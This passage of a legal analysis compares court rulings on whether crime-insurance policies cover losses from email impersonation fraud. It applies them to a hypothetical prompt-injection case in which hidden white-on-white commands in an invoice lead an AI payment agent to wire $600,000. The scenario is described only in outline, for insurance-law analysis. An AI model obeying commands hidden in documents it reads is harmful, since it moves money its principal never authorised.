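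Her conclusion relies heavily on the policy's definition of computer fraud as the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. On her reading, the fraud was not complete until the transfer happened, and the money was lost at the same moment, so nothing could come between the fraud and the loss. The Fifth Circuit considered similar wording but started from the email, so every later act by Apache's staff could come between the two. Travelers asked the Sixth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused, according to Hunton's *Sixth Circuit Declines Reconsideration of American Tooling Center's Spoofing Win*.

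Judge Pryor (2019), in *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc*, went further and adopted a proximate cause test for the Eleventh Circuit, applying Georgia law. At 9:10 one morning in July 2015, Loann Lien, the controller of a staffing company, received an email in the name of a managing director, Josh Nazarian. It described a secret acquisition and told her to deal only with an outside lawyer, "Mark Leach", who then emailed her the bank details. Lien and a colleague set up the transfer. Wells Fargo held it and asked for verification, so Lien checked with Leach, who told her that Nazarian had approved the transfer. The bank released more than $1.7 million at 11:21.

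The insurer argued from dictionaries that "directly" means "immediately". Pryor accepted that it sometimes does, but took it to mean "proximately" in the phrase "resulting directly from", which is about causation. The bank's intervention did not break the causal link, because the scammers had told Lien to deal only with Leach and so had an answer ready if anyone asked questions.

Judge Tjoflat dissented, counting eleven steps between the first email and the loss. Wells Fargo had warned Lien that impostor fraud was rising and that she should verify the person making the request. She could have telephoned Nazarian, but she checked with Leach. Tjoflat would have let a jury decide whether her response to the warning, rather than the email, caused the loss. He agreed with the majority on the legal test, which suggests that an insurer can still contest proximate cause if the insured ignored a clear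 warning.

The most recent of these appellate decisions is *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc* (2022), written by Judge VanDyke for the Ninth Circuit. Krystale Allen, an accounts clerk at a Californian property manager, received emails in her boss's name and wired $50,000 and then $150,000 to a company called Zang Investments. When a third email asked for $470,000, she became suspicious and asked her real boss, but it was too late to stop the earlier transfers. The trial court dismissed the claim because Allen had initiated the transfers. VanDyke found "no intervening event" and thought the trial court's reasoning was circular, since treating a deceived employee's payment as authorised would remove cover whenever the fraud succeeded.

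VanDyke added that this loss was arguably more direct than American Tooling's, because Ernst & Haas didn't owe anybody the money it paid. Law360's *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc., et al* (2022) records that the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, a trade group, warned the court about the expansion of fraud cover, and that the full Ninth Circuit declined to review the decision a week later.

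### Which decisions really conflict

Four other decisions often appear in the same lists, though three of them leave the question about tricked employees unanswered.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co. of America* (2016), a payroll contractor was allowed to draw money from its client's account to pay the client's taxes, but kept the money. The trial court found no direct loss from the use of a computer. The Ninth Circuit relied on a different phrase, holding that "fraudulently cause a transfer" requires an unauthorised transfer, and the client had authorised these. It sent back a dispute over $11,991.89 that the contractor may have taken without permission. Moore and VanDyke both distinguished the case as theft by someone the insured had trusted with its money. No false information sent through a computer had caused the transfers.

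In *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance Co* (9th Cir. 2017), a fraudster induced a firm to wire its clients' funds overseas. Blaney McMurtry's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Coverage Under Crime Policy for Client Funds Lost* (2017) explains that the trial court found no direct loss, but the appeals court upheld the result on other grounds. An insurer can cite the appeal decision on what counts as entering a computer, but not as an appellate ruling on directness.

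In Medidata's case, spoofed emails led three employees to enter and approve a transfer, and the Second Circuit found that the loss was direct. Troutman's *New Case May Signal Greater Likelihood That Insurers Are on the Hook* reports the court's reasoning that the emails set events in motion and that the rest happened quickly once they had arrived. The court seems to have given some weight to that speed.

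In the Fifth Circuit case *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021), a metal manufacturer sent $1,025,881.13 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. Three employees took part in each transfer, the last of them by telephone with the bank. Axis paid $100,000 under the social engineering cover but refused to pay under the computer cover, which had a $1 million limit. The trial court held that the employees' own acts caused the loss. The appeals court found for Axis on a separate condition, because the manufacturer knew of the transfers. It did not decide whether the loss was direct, which it called "a complicated question". The Fifth Circuit evidently does not think its decision in Apache's case settled that question, even for its own judges.

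| Insured | Court or judge | Binding precedent? | What the loss had to result directly from | Did an employee's act break the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Fifth Circuit, 2016 | No | Use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | Yes |
| Pestmaster | Ninth Circuit, 2016 | No | Use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | Not the issue on appeal: the insured had authorised the transfers |
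| Taylor & Lieberman | Ninth Circuit, 2017 | No | Several kinds of listed fraud | Not decided on appeal |
| Medidata | Second Circuit, 2018 | No | Fraudulent entry of, or change to, data | No |
| American Tooling | Moore for the Sixth Circuit, 2018 | Yes | Use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | No |
| Principle Solutions | Pryor for the Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | Yes | A fraudulent instruction that the insured received | No |
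| Mississippi Silicon | Fifth Circuit, 2021 | No | Fraudulent entry or alteration of data or programs | Left open |
| Ernst & Haas | VanDyke for the Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Yes | Use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | No |

The real disagreement is between Apache's case and those of American Tooling and Ernst & Haas. The policy wording and the facts are nearly the same in all three, and differences between Texas, Michigan and California law do not obviously explain the results. Principle Solutions' policy is different because it named an instruction "initially received by" the insured as the cause of loss. A clause like that presupposes that somebody at the company will act on the instruction, so it would make little sense to say that acting on it breaks the causal link.

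The insured won all three of the binding decisions. American Tooling's own lawyer called the ruling in that case the first published federal opinion to analyse in detail whether an email scam can cause a direct loss through computer fraud (Insurance Journal, 2018). In 2016 the Fifth Circuit had also relied on a Texas preference for reading identical policy wording the same way everywhere. That preference helped the insurer because the only contrary ruling the parties discussed was the Connecticut decision in *Owens*, which the court that issued it had vacated. Published opinions from the Sixth and Ninth Circuits now go the other way, so a Texas policyholder can argue that the preference no longer favours the insurer.

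These decisions are binding only in a qualified sense, because the federal courts were predicting how a state's highest court would read a contract, and the state court may later disagree. VanDyke was also deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, so he had to assume the company's account of the facts was true.

### InComm and the machine that paid twice

The Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc., et al v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018) is the causation decision closest to a loss caused by an AI agent, because a machine made the mistake, whereas a person made it in all of the disputes above.

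The insured, known as InComm, sold "chits" in shops such as Walgreens. A customer who bought a chit could add its value to a prepaid debit card by ringing a free number and entering the card number and the chit's PIN. An interactive voice response system made up of eight computers took the calls and credited the cards. Nobody at InComm looked at individual redemptions.

Because of a flaw in the system, when two callers tried to redeem the same chit at the same moment, one call credited the card and the other returned the chit to its unredeemed state, so it could be used again. Between November 2013 and May 2014, fraudsters made 25,553 false redemptions with 1,988 chits, or about 13 for each chit. InComm lost $11.4 million, about $446 for each redemption. The appeal concerned the $10.7 million that had gone onto cards issued by one bank, Bancorp.

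InComm's policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer", as Apache's did. The trial court held that the fraudsters had used telephones, which are not computers. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed, reasoning that to use something is to employ it for a purpose, and that the callers had employed InComm's computers to obtain credit they weren't entitled to. It didn't matter what device they held or whether they knew that a computer had answered. This helps the insured in claim B, because a fraudster who hides commands in an invoice employs the company's agent in much the same sense, without logging in to anything.

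InComm still lost, because the court separated the fraud from the loss by four steps:

1. The fraudsters manipulated the telephone system, and a card gained purchasing power. None of InComm's money had moved yet.
2. InComm sent an equal sum to an account at Bancorp, usually within 24 hours, although its contract allowed 15 days.
3. The cardholder bought something with the card.
4. Bancorp paid the shop from that account.

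InComm argued that it lost the money at the second step. The court put the loss at the fourth, because until then InComm could still stop the money from leaving. InComm had done so once, when it spotted fraud on some cards and blocked them without telling Bancorp, and $1.9 million was still in the account when the court ruled. InComm therefore lost the money only when Bancorp paid the shops, which might be days, months or years after the call. The court held that one event results directly from another if it follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption", and that InComm's loss did not meet this test.

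The court admitted that events might not always happen in this order. A fraudster could spend the money within minutes, before InComm had sent anything to Bancorp, and the loss might then follow the fraud very quickly. But InComm had always said that its loss occurred when it paid Bancorp. The court would not consider an argument that InComm hadn't made, though a different insured on the same facts could make it.

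The decision's authority is also limited. It is unpublished, and nineteen months later Pryor's published opinion for the same court, also under Georgia law, gave "resulting directly from" the looser meaning without mentioning the earlier decision. On a proximate cause test InComm would have had a good claim, because fraudsters who load a card illegally will obviously spend the money and the card's issuer will then pay the shop. The gap between the two readings looks large on these facts, although the court in InComm's case said in a footnote that it "may be smaller than it appears", since legal dictionaries define proximate cause partly in terms of directness.

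Moore treated InComm's case as support for her own result because she thought it suggested that the loss would have been direct if the point of no return had come when InComm transferred the money. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) says the court "acknowledged" this. That overstates the ruling, because the court rejected InComm's date for the loss and never ruled on what would have followed if the date had been right. It also counted InComm's transfer to Bancorp among the intervening acts. The trial court had gone further. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision of Insurance Policy*, it held that the loss resulted immediately from InComm's own decision to wire the funds.

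### Why an agent may do better than a clerk

Courts that rejected claims like claim A found a human choice between the computer and the loss, and the argument for claim B starts from that reasoning. The trial court in Mississippi Silicon's case pointed to the employees who initiated and approved the transfers. The trial court in American Tooling's case pointed to the staff's checks and approvals, and the Fifth Circuit to Apache's decision to pay its invoices. In claim B nobody makes a choice after the invoice arrives. The agent reads the text and instructs the bank, and both are computer operations. If a virus passed through three programs before moving any money, few people would call the second program an intervening cause.

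InComm's case supports this. The court listed the events that had to follow a false redemption before InComm lost money: InComm's transfer, the cardholder's purchase and Bancorp's payment. In processing the calls, the telephone system had also accepted the requests, credited the cards and reset the chits, but the court did not list these steps and treated them as part of the fraud.

The Mississippi Silicon opinion offers further support. The Fifth Circuit said that the policy's condition about the company's knowledge limited the cover to cases where "a computer itself is tricked into fraudulently transferring funds", which describes claim B almost exactly. The insurer had also stressed that the fraudulent emails could take no action in the email system, and the court agreed that they introduced no data or programs able to "independently instruct" it. A hidden command in an invoice can instruct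 an agent that reads it. The court's remarks aren't binding, and the judges were surely not thinking of language models, but it is unusual for a ruling against an insured to describe so closely a loss that would have been covered.

Insurers can reasonably reply that an AI agent is not much like InComm's telephone system. The agent reads an invoice, compares it with other information and chooses an action, and it may refuse. The deceptive email in OpenAI's example worked only half the time in testing, so the text did not determine the result. Dictionary definitions also help insurers a little. One definition of "direct" that Moore quotes is "without intermediary agents", and one in InComm's case refers to "an intervening agency or influence". An insurer could argue that something which weighs a request and then acts on it is the kind of intermediary these definitions describe, although their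 writers did not mean software agents.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the fraudster is still using software, even if it is unpredictable and the fraud takes several attempts. Second, if a court accepts the comparison with a clerk, the business is in the same position as in claim A, where the three published appellate opinions favour the insured. The business can argue that the agent is a machine and, if that fails, that it is a deceived employee whose payment was the natural result of the fraud. On directness alone, claim B should therefore do at least as well as claim A in any court.

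A company's earlier decision to let an agent pay bills without supervision cannot come between a later fraud and the loss, though an insurer might also argue that this decision was the real cause. The decision may have been unwise, and an insurer may ask about it before selling the policy.

The argument matters most where courts tend to refuse computer fraud cover because an employee was tricked into paying. A federal court in California or Michigan would probably find both losses direct, so replacing the clerk with an agent would change little. A court that followed Apache's case would probably refuse claim A under the computer fraud cover, leaving $100,000 of social engineering cover for a $600,000 loss. If the same court accepted that the agent was merely a computer, and the business met the policy's other conditions, the insurer would pay $575,000 on claim B. This result is awkward because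 the company with no human check would recover far more than the company with one, and a judge who noticed this might try to avoid it.

An insurer can already rely on the Apache decision, in which Apache lost partly because it owed the money. If a fraudster alters the bank details on a genuine $600,000 invoice, a court following that decision could say that the business's debt caused the agent to pay, just as Apache's debt caused its staff to pay. The business has a stronger claim if the whole invoice is invented, because there is then no debt that could have caused the payment. VanDyke drew the same distinction when he compared Ernst & Haas's loss with American Tooling's. Moore's analogy of the snatched bill is a good answer to the insurer in either case, but a court in Texas doesn't have to follow it.

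### Approvals, delays and several agents

Few companies will let an agent send $600,000 without any further step, and each step gives the insurer something to point to.

If the agent prepares the payment and a finance manager approves it, a human decision again comes between the fraud and the loss. The approval could defeat the claim under Apache but would not under American Tooling, where the assistant comptroller's approval made no difference. Under a proximate cause test, the approval is plainly foreseeable, because the fraudster knows that companies approve large payments and relies on the manager trusting what the agent has prepared. The causal link is stronger if the hidden text also made the agent describe the supplier as verified, because the fraud then shaped what the manager saw.

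A warning is a greater threat to the business's insurance claim than an approval. If the bank holds the transfer, warns of impostor fraud and asks for confirmation, and the manager confirms without looking at the invoice, the facts are close to those that led Judge Tjoflat to dissent. The majority replied that the scammers had prepared for such questions. Hidden text that tells the agent how to respond to a bank's query would show similar preparation. If the text contains no such instructions and the agent or manager dismisses the warning, the insurer has a better argument that the dismissal was an independent cause of the loss.

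Delay matters less than the word "immediate" suggests, at least if the court counts from the transfer. An agent might accept a false invoice on Monday for a payment run on Friday, leaving the company four days to cancel. An insurer would compare this with the time InComm had to block cards, which saved it $1.9 million. But American Tooling also had time, because the impostor sent one request for a new account on April 3, 2015, and Gizinski did not wire the money until April 8. Moore still found the loss immediate because she looked at the moment the money left. A court that counted from the arrival of the false invoice, as the InComm court counted from the telephone calls, could decide the Friday payment differently.

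What the agent hands over probably matters more than how long it takes. A wire to the fraudster's account puts the money beyond the company's control at once. But if hidden text in a customer's complaint leads a service agent to issue $600,000 of store credit or prepaid card balances, the company has promised value but hasn't yet lost anything, and it can cancel the credit until someone spends it. These facts are almost the same as InComm's. The company's claim would probably fail on the strict reading, but it would be reasonable under Pryor's reading, because spending the credit is the purpose of the fraud.

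A company may also divide the work between several agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them to orders, a third checking for fraud and a fourth sending the money. An insurer would describe these as intermediate steps and actors. In response, the business could cite the court's treatment of the eight computers in InComm's telephone system as one system, without counting the handovers between them. Agents that belong to the same company and pass along the same false text seem similar to those computers. If one agent belongs to an outside payment processor that holds the money for a while, the case looks more like Bancorp, and the outcome may depend on whether the insured could still stop the payment.

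Later agents can also add their own mistakes. Suppose the fraudster uses the hidden text to request $60,000, the first agent passes that figure on correctly, and the payment agent misplaces a decimal point and sends $600,000. The fraud is the direct cause of the first $60,000 on either reading. The other $540,000 came from an error that the fraudster neither planned nor encouraged. A court might hold that a software error in handling the payment was foreseeable, or that it was an independent cause, and no decision on tricked employees is similar enough to settle the question.

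### When every fraud uses a computer

The strongest objection to claim B is that if an email were enough, computer fraud cover would become cover for fraud in general, which is not what the insurer sold. The Ninth Circuit made this point in Pestmaster's case, and the Fifth Circuit made it again in 2016, observing that almost all fraudulent schemes, if not all, would involve some communication by computer. This objection, which does not depend on counting steps, is more pressing for AI agents because they read invoices as well as paying them.

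The business can answer that the worry was about computers that merely carried a message. The email in Apache was incidental because people believed it and paid, and a telephone call or letter might have worked as well. In claim B, the fraudster deceived the computer itself. If a clerk had been doing the computer's job, the clerk would not have seen the white text on a white background.

This answer works well for hidden commands but much less well for a plain forgery. If the invoice would have deceived a competent clerk in the same way, the computer was incidental to the fraud, as the Second Circuit said it was to the doctors' false claims in Universal American's case. A court that wanted to limit computer fraud cover could ask whether the trick depended on a machine reading the invoice. That test is not in the wording of these policies, but the Fifth Circuit's idea of an incidental email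 was not in the wording either.

The insured can also answer that insurers chose the words. In Pestmaster's case the Ninth Circuit conceded that Travelers could have drafted its clause more narrowly. Two years later Moore counted the same failure against Travelers, citing the narrower wording of Universal American's policy. Fear that cover will grow too wide is a better reason for an insurer to change its policy or its price than for a court to give "directly" a meaning that excludes losses the clause otherwise describes. This is especially so after three appellate courts have published opinions rejecting such a meaning in cases where employees were tricked.

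If courts do distinguish hidden commands from plain forgeries, the insured business will need evidence of which one caused its agent to pay. An invoice may contain both a hidden command to pay and false details that a clerk would also have accepted. The insured bears the burden of proof on this point, so a business that kept the payment record but not the text its agent read may be unable to show that the computer's role in the loss was more than incidental.

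## Willing transfers, knowledge and consent

A business can prove that a computer fraud directly caused its loss and still recover nothing, because cover under many crime policies also depends on what the insured knew or intended. Some policies exclude losses where the insured willingly handed over the money. Others cover a transfer only if the insured neither knew of it nor agreed to it, or exclude payments the insured made in reliance on an emailed instruction. Insurers also use a related exclusion for data entered by someone with authority to use the system, whatever that person believed.

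A company knows and intends things through its staff, so courts in these cases have looked at the employee who sent the money. When an AI agent sends it, there may be no employee whose knowledge a court can examine.

### Tricked into a voluntary payment

Speights lost his $250,000 claim because of an exclusion for "voluntary parting" with property. The exclusion applied if a fraudulent scheme or trick induced the law firm, or anyone the firm had entrusted with the property, to give it up. Speights argued that people do not act voluntarily if they are unaware of what they are doing. The Court of Appeals of South Carolina replied that the bookkeeper "did intend to wire the funds and did so voluntarily", although she did not intend the outcome.

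The court followed *Midlothian Enterprises*, a 2020 federal decision from Virginia, in which an employee wired money to Alabama after a hacker emailed her as the company's president. The judge in that case called the transfer voluntary because the company's normal practice gave the employee authority to make such transfers, and because she made this one freely once she believed she had instructions. Federal trial courts in New York, Ohio and Washington had reasoned similarly. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog written for policyholders, calls the result part of a national trend.

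*Morris James*, a 2013 Delaware decision, reached the opposite result. A law firm deposited a client's forged cheque and wired money to a third party on the client's instructions. The policy's forgery clause covered the loss but its false pretence exclusion excluded it, so the court found the two clauses ambiguous when read together and ruled for the firm. The South Carolina judges distinguished the case because Speights's forgery endorsement did not cover a fake invoice. The exclusion is therefore easiest to defeat when another clause specifically covers the same loss.

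Courts may treat a payment made under pressure differently. In November 2017 ransomware locked G&G Oil, an Indiana company, out of its computers. After consulting the FBI, the company paid the hackers four bitcoins, worth nearly $35,000, and regained access. Its crime policy covered loss resulting directly from the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer, but the insurer refused to pay, arguing in part that G&G Oil had sent the bitcoins voluntarily. In *G&G Oil Co. of Indiana, Inc. v. Continental Western Insurance Co.* (2021), Justice David of the Indiana Supreme Court wrote that the payment was voluntary only in the sense that the company made it consciously. It "more closely resembled one made under duress", so it did not break the causal link between the attack and the loss.

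G&G Oil knew what it was paying for and Speights's bookkeeper did not, yet only the Speights court called the payment truly voluntary. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because G&G Oil's insurer used the word "voluntary" to argue about causation, and the exclusion in Speights applied to tricks, not threats.

The Indiana court also defined "fraudulently cause a transfer" as "to obtain by trick", and sent the case back because nobody had yet established how the hackers got in. It observed that a hacker who finds a system without safeguards might not need to trick anyone. The court's definition helps the business in claim B, because a bare command to pay is hard to call false, but hiding it in white type is plainly a trick. An insurer could use the remark about safeguards against a business that did nothing to filter what its agent reads, though the hidden text would still be a trick.

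### Knowing of the payment but not of the fraud

Funds transfer fraud cover often applies only to transfers made "without an insured's knowledge or consent". The clearest ruling on these words comes from an Alberta case between The Brick, a furniture retailer, and its insurer, Chubb.

In August 2010 a caller posing as a new employee of Toshiba, one of The Brick's suppliers, persuaded its accounts department to fax him payment documents. The Brick then received an email and another call giving a new bank account for Toshiba. An employee entered it in the payment system without contacting Toshiba, and The Brick paid ten invoices, worth more than $338,000, into the account. Theall Group's *Social Engineering Fraud* (2017) recounts how the impostors next pretended to be a second supplier, Sealy, and gave the same account number. When the payment system rejected the duplicate, they said that Sealy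 and Toshiba had merged. Toshiba then called to ask for its money. The Brick recovered $113,847 and claimed the remaining $224,475 from its insurer.

Field Law's *The Brick Warehouse LP v Chubb Insurance Company Of Canada* (2017) reproduces the main passages of Justice Fraser's judgment in Chubb's favour. The policy did not define "knowledge" or "consent", so she gave them their ordinary meanings. Consent can mean "permission for something to happen", and an employee had permitted the bank to transfer the money. The policy did not mention "informed consent", and Fraser thought the parties would probably not have been in court if it had.

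She gave a second reason, which could matter more for AI agents. The cover applied only if a third party had instructed the bank. A third party had sent the emails to The Brick, but The Brick's own employee had instructed the bank. It made no difference that the employee was "simply a pawn in the fraudster's scheme".

The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Taylor & Lieberman*, because the accounting firm knew about the wires even though it did not know the requests were fraudulent. The trial judge in Medidata's case disagreed. Field Law reports that he held that both the funds transfer cover and the computer fraud cover applied, because a trick had produced the employees' knowledge and consent, and "larceny by trick is still larceny". The Second Circuit upheld the award on the computer fraud cover, so his view of consent carries less weight.

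Fraser's reading fits the words better. "Knowledge" most naturally refers to the transfer, and a clerk who types in an amount and an account number knows about it. But Fraser's reasoning depends on there being such a clerk, and in claim B no employee sees the amount or the account number before the money leaves.

### Instructions that arrive by email

The Seventh Circuit's June 2026 decision for the insurer Hartford concerned an exclusion that combines a state of mind with a method of communication. The insured, the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, is a non-profit corporation that administers insolvent insurance companies in Illinois. Gail and Walling (2025), in *Brief and Required Short Appendix of Appellant*, describe how hackers collected the chief financial officer's email password through a fake login page and changed his inbox rules to divert incoming mail before he saw it. The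 hackers then told the controller and assistant controller to make eight wire transfers, and the office never recovered almost $4 million of the money.

A break-in of this kind is close to the standard example of computer fraud, and Hartford's motion to dismiss relied only on the exclusion, whose key words were "good faith" and "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction sent to the Insured". Property Insurance Coverage Law notes the office's argument that, on Hartford's reading, a theft might be covered if the hacker used internal chat or a document but not if the hacker used email. The office also argued that this reading would make its computer fraud rider worthless. The court disagreed, Carlton Fields explains, because the rider still covered computer fraud that did not involve relying on an emailed instruction.

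The office's second insurer, HSB, accepted that its social engineering cover applied, with a $250,000 sublimit, but denied the claim under its computer fraud cover. The latter covered loss that was a direct result of "Computer Crimes", which included fraudulent or unauthorised input of data by anyone outside the insured organisation. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claim. According to Simpson Thacher, she reasoned that sending an email requires the input of data, so each fraudulent email could be a computer crime, and that each wire transfer was a direct response to such an email. She also noted that HSB had paid under a part of the social engineering cover that did not rule out recovery under the computer fraud cover as well.

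The HSB ruling has limited authority. It decided only that the case could continue. According to Gail and Walling, the court dismissed the claims against HSB with prejudice in July 2025, so the office can't bring them again.

For an AI agent, how the invoice arrives could decide whether Hartford's exclusion applies. An invoice emailed to a mailbox that the agent reads is probably "sent to the Insured", because the Seventh Circuit looked only at the recipient. An invoice that a supplier uploads through a portal, or text that the agent finds on a web page, does not come by email, so the exclusion may not apply. A hidden command also fits the word "instruction" better than an ordinary invoice does. That helps the insurer here because the word is in an exclusion, although it helped the business when the policy covered the insertion of fraudulent instructions.

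The business could argue that software does not act in "good faith" or "reliance", and that no person relied on the email. This argument is reasonable because courts read exclusions narrowly. But accepting it would make the exclusion depend on whether a clerk or an AI agent opened the email, and the Seventh Circuit showed little willingness to add limits that the clause does not state.

### Data entered by a natural person

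In 2018 two appeals courts considered an exclusion for data entry in policies issued by Travelers. In the first case, an employee of Aqua Star, a seafood company, entered a hacker's bank details in the company's computer system. Mondaq reports that the company used those details to prepare wire instructions for its bank. Aqua Star sent the hacker $713,890 in four payments.

In *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018), the Ninth Circuit assumed that the policy generally covered this kind of fraud but held that an exclusion applied. The exclusion removed cover for losses that came "directly or indirectly" from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the company's computer system. Authorised employees had changed the wiring information and approved the payments, which was enough for the exclusion to apply. According to Field Law, the trial court had rejected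 an argument that the exclusion was meant only for "inside jobs".

Three months later Travelers lost to American Tooling in the Sixth Circuit, which also held that an exclusion for data entry did not apply. Circuit Barrister's *Sixth Circuit* (2018) explains that by entering the payment details, the treasurer was giving instructions to a computer, which the policy's definition of data left out. The Ninth Circuit did not draw this distinction and treated both the new bank details and the approval of the wires as data.

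In law a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity, so an AI agent is not one. On its ordinary meaning, the exclusion therefore applies when a clerk types in a fraudster's bank details but not when an agent enters them. In a court that followed *Aqua Star*, the business in claim A would have only its $100,000 of social engineering cover. The business in claim B could collect $575,000 if it met the other conditions of the computer fraud cover.

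An insurer can't close this gap by attributing the agent's act to the company that deployed it, because the company isn't a natural person either. The insurer would have to attribute the data entry to a particular employee.

The words "directly or indirectly" give the insurer a better argument. Suppose an accounts assistant downloads the invoice from an email and adds it to the agent's queue. A natural person with authority has put electronic data into the system, and the loss indirectly results from that. The exclusion probably applies, even though the assistant made no decision about payment. It may also apply if a dishonest supplier uploads the invoice through its own portal account, since the clause is not limited to employees. It should not apply if a thief uses a stolen password, because the thief has no authority to enter the system. Nor should it apply if the invoice goes straight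 from an open mailbox to the agent.

Insurers might go further and argue that the exclusion applies because the employee who configured the agent typed the instructions that led it to pay. But this reading would exclude every loss involving software that an employee had set up, and courts construe exclusions against insurers. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the agent's standing instructions might not be "data".

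The difference between claims A and B looks accidental. The exclusion's drafter probably assumed that people enter data, and a judge may be reluctant to give a business more cover because it no longer uses a person for that task. Yet the Ninth Circuit enforced the exclusion as written against an insured, and a later court would need a good reason to read the same words more loosely when the literal reading favours the insured. Travelers and other insurers can avoid the problem in new policies by deleting "natural person" or adding software to the clause.

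### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

The exclusion for data entry depends on who performed the act. A clause about knowledge or consent also requires a court to decide what the company knew when no employee was watching. Contract and consumer law offer some guidance, but none of it was written for insurance claims.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual, and allows such programs to form binding contracts even if no individual was aware of what they did. The Act makes a company responsible for its software's act without treating anyone at the company as having known of it, which helps a business claiming under a policy that requires a lack of knowledge. The official commentary is more useful to insurers, because it finds the necessary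 intention in the programming and use of the machine. It also says that later software might act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, also concerned responsibility. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. As the tribunal described it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages. It held the airline responsible for the information its website gave a customer, and made no finding that anyone at Air Canada knew of the chatbot's answer.

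The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its usual price data. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, and sold ether for bitcoin at around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and later argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake B2C2 knew about.

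No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price as a precaution and had not known that other traders would accept it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances.

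In claim B, the closest equivalent to the programmer is the employee who gave the agent its instructions and permissions, since the company that trained the underlying AI model knows nothing about the customer's invoices. That employee knew that the agent would pay suppliers but did not know about this payment. The business therefore had "knowledge" only if the word means knowing that transfers of this general kind would happen. In a clause about a transfer from a specific account, it more naturally means knowledge of the particular transfer. On Lord Mance's approach, a finance director who learned of the forged invoice would obviously not have approved the payment.

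*Quoine* also concerned a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input. The majority could look to the programmer's knowledge because the program did only what he had written. An AI agent may respond differently to the same invoice on two occasions, and the employee who configured it may have had no idea what it would do with a hidden command. This weakens any argument that the employee knew of the payment by virtue of having configured the agent.

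### Consent in advance

An insurer that proves consent does not also need to prove knowledge. Fraser said that The Brick would have no cover if it "knew about, or consented to" the bank instructions.

The insurer would argue that people often consent to payments without considering each one. Someone who sets up a direct debit consents to next year's electricity bills, and a company consents to every salary its payroll software pays. A business that gives an agent bank credentials and tells it to pay invoices without asking has made the same choice. The business did not know this invoice was forged, but neither did The Brick's employee, and Fraser held that consent does not have to be informed.

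The business would answer that nobody agreed to this payment. In The Brick's case, an employee instructed the bank to move money to an account the employee had accepted as Toshiba's. A general permission to pay suppliers is much less specific than that instruction. A variation on the payroll example also supports the business. Suppose a thief breaks into the payroll database and adds an invented employee, whom the software pays at the end of the month. The company agreed to let the software pay salaries, but few people would say it consented to paying the thief.

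The agent's exact permissions may settle the matter. If the business told the agent to pay only accounts on an approved list, and hidden text led it to add a new one, a payment to that account was outside its permission. If the business allowed it to accept new bank details from any supplier's invoice, a payment made on an ordinary forged invoice is of the kind the business permitted. The insurer's argument is then quite strong, because only knowledge of the fraud is missing. If a finance manager approves the agent's payments in weekly batches, the insurer can also point to a person who consented, even if the manager did not look at each invoice.

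A business does not consent to fraud merely by knowing that agents are vulnerable to hidden commands, just as it does not consent by knowing that clerks fall for fake emails. Accepting a risk is different from agreeing to the event, and insurance would be of little use if buying it for a known risk counted as consent.

Even if the company wins on consent, it still faces Fraser's second reason, that the cover required a third party to instruct the bank. In claim B, the company's own agent gave the instruction, using the company's credentials. The company could argue that the fraudster used the agent to send the instruction, as the callers used InComm's computers. But treating the agent as the company's tool, as US contract law does, makes the instruction look like the company's own. Under wording like The Brick's, the insurer probably has the better case overall.

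### Can software part with money voluntarily?

The reasoning in Speights's case is difficult to apply to an AI agent because that reasoning relied on the bookkeeper's intention. One of the reasons given in *Midlothian* applies to the agent in claim B, since it had authority to make payments of this type. For the other reason to apply, a court would have to say that the agent made the payment freely because it believed it had instructions.

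The business could argue that "anyone" to whom it entrusted property means a person, and that no person gave anything up. Criminal law has an old precedent for something like this. In *R v Hands* (1887), an English court held that a man committed larceny when he used a metal disc in place of a penny to get a cigarette from an automatic box. The owner had agreed to part with cigarettes only for real coins. The business could likewise say that it agreed to part with money only for real invoices, and that the fraudster tricked a machine.

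The insurer would reply that the exclusion also covers a voluntary parting "by you", and that a company that pays its bills through software is itself parting with the money. It could add that an AI agent, unlike a cigarette box, reads an invoice and chooses what to do. The bookkeeper's employer presumably also agreed to pay only genuine bills, but that did not help Speights.

To show that its loss was direct, the business could argue that the agent is a machine or, if that fails, a deceived employee. The second argument is risky under a policy with a voluntary parting exclusion, because the exclusion removes cover for payments that a deceived employee makes. Under such a policy, the business would do better to argue throughout that the agent is a machine.

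| Clause | Claim A: tricked employee | Claim B: deceived agent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary parting exclusion (Speights) | Excluded | Close to even |
| Funds transfer "without knowledge or consent" (The Brick) | Not covered in Alberta | Leans towards the insurer, mainly because the agent instructed the bank |
| Reliance on an emailed instruction (Hartford) | Excluded if the invoice came by email | Probably excluded if it came by email, but not if it came through a portal or web page |
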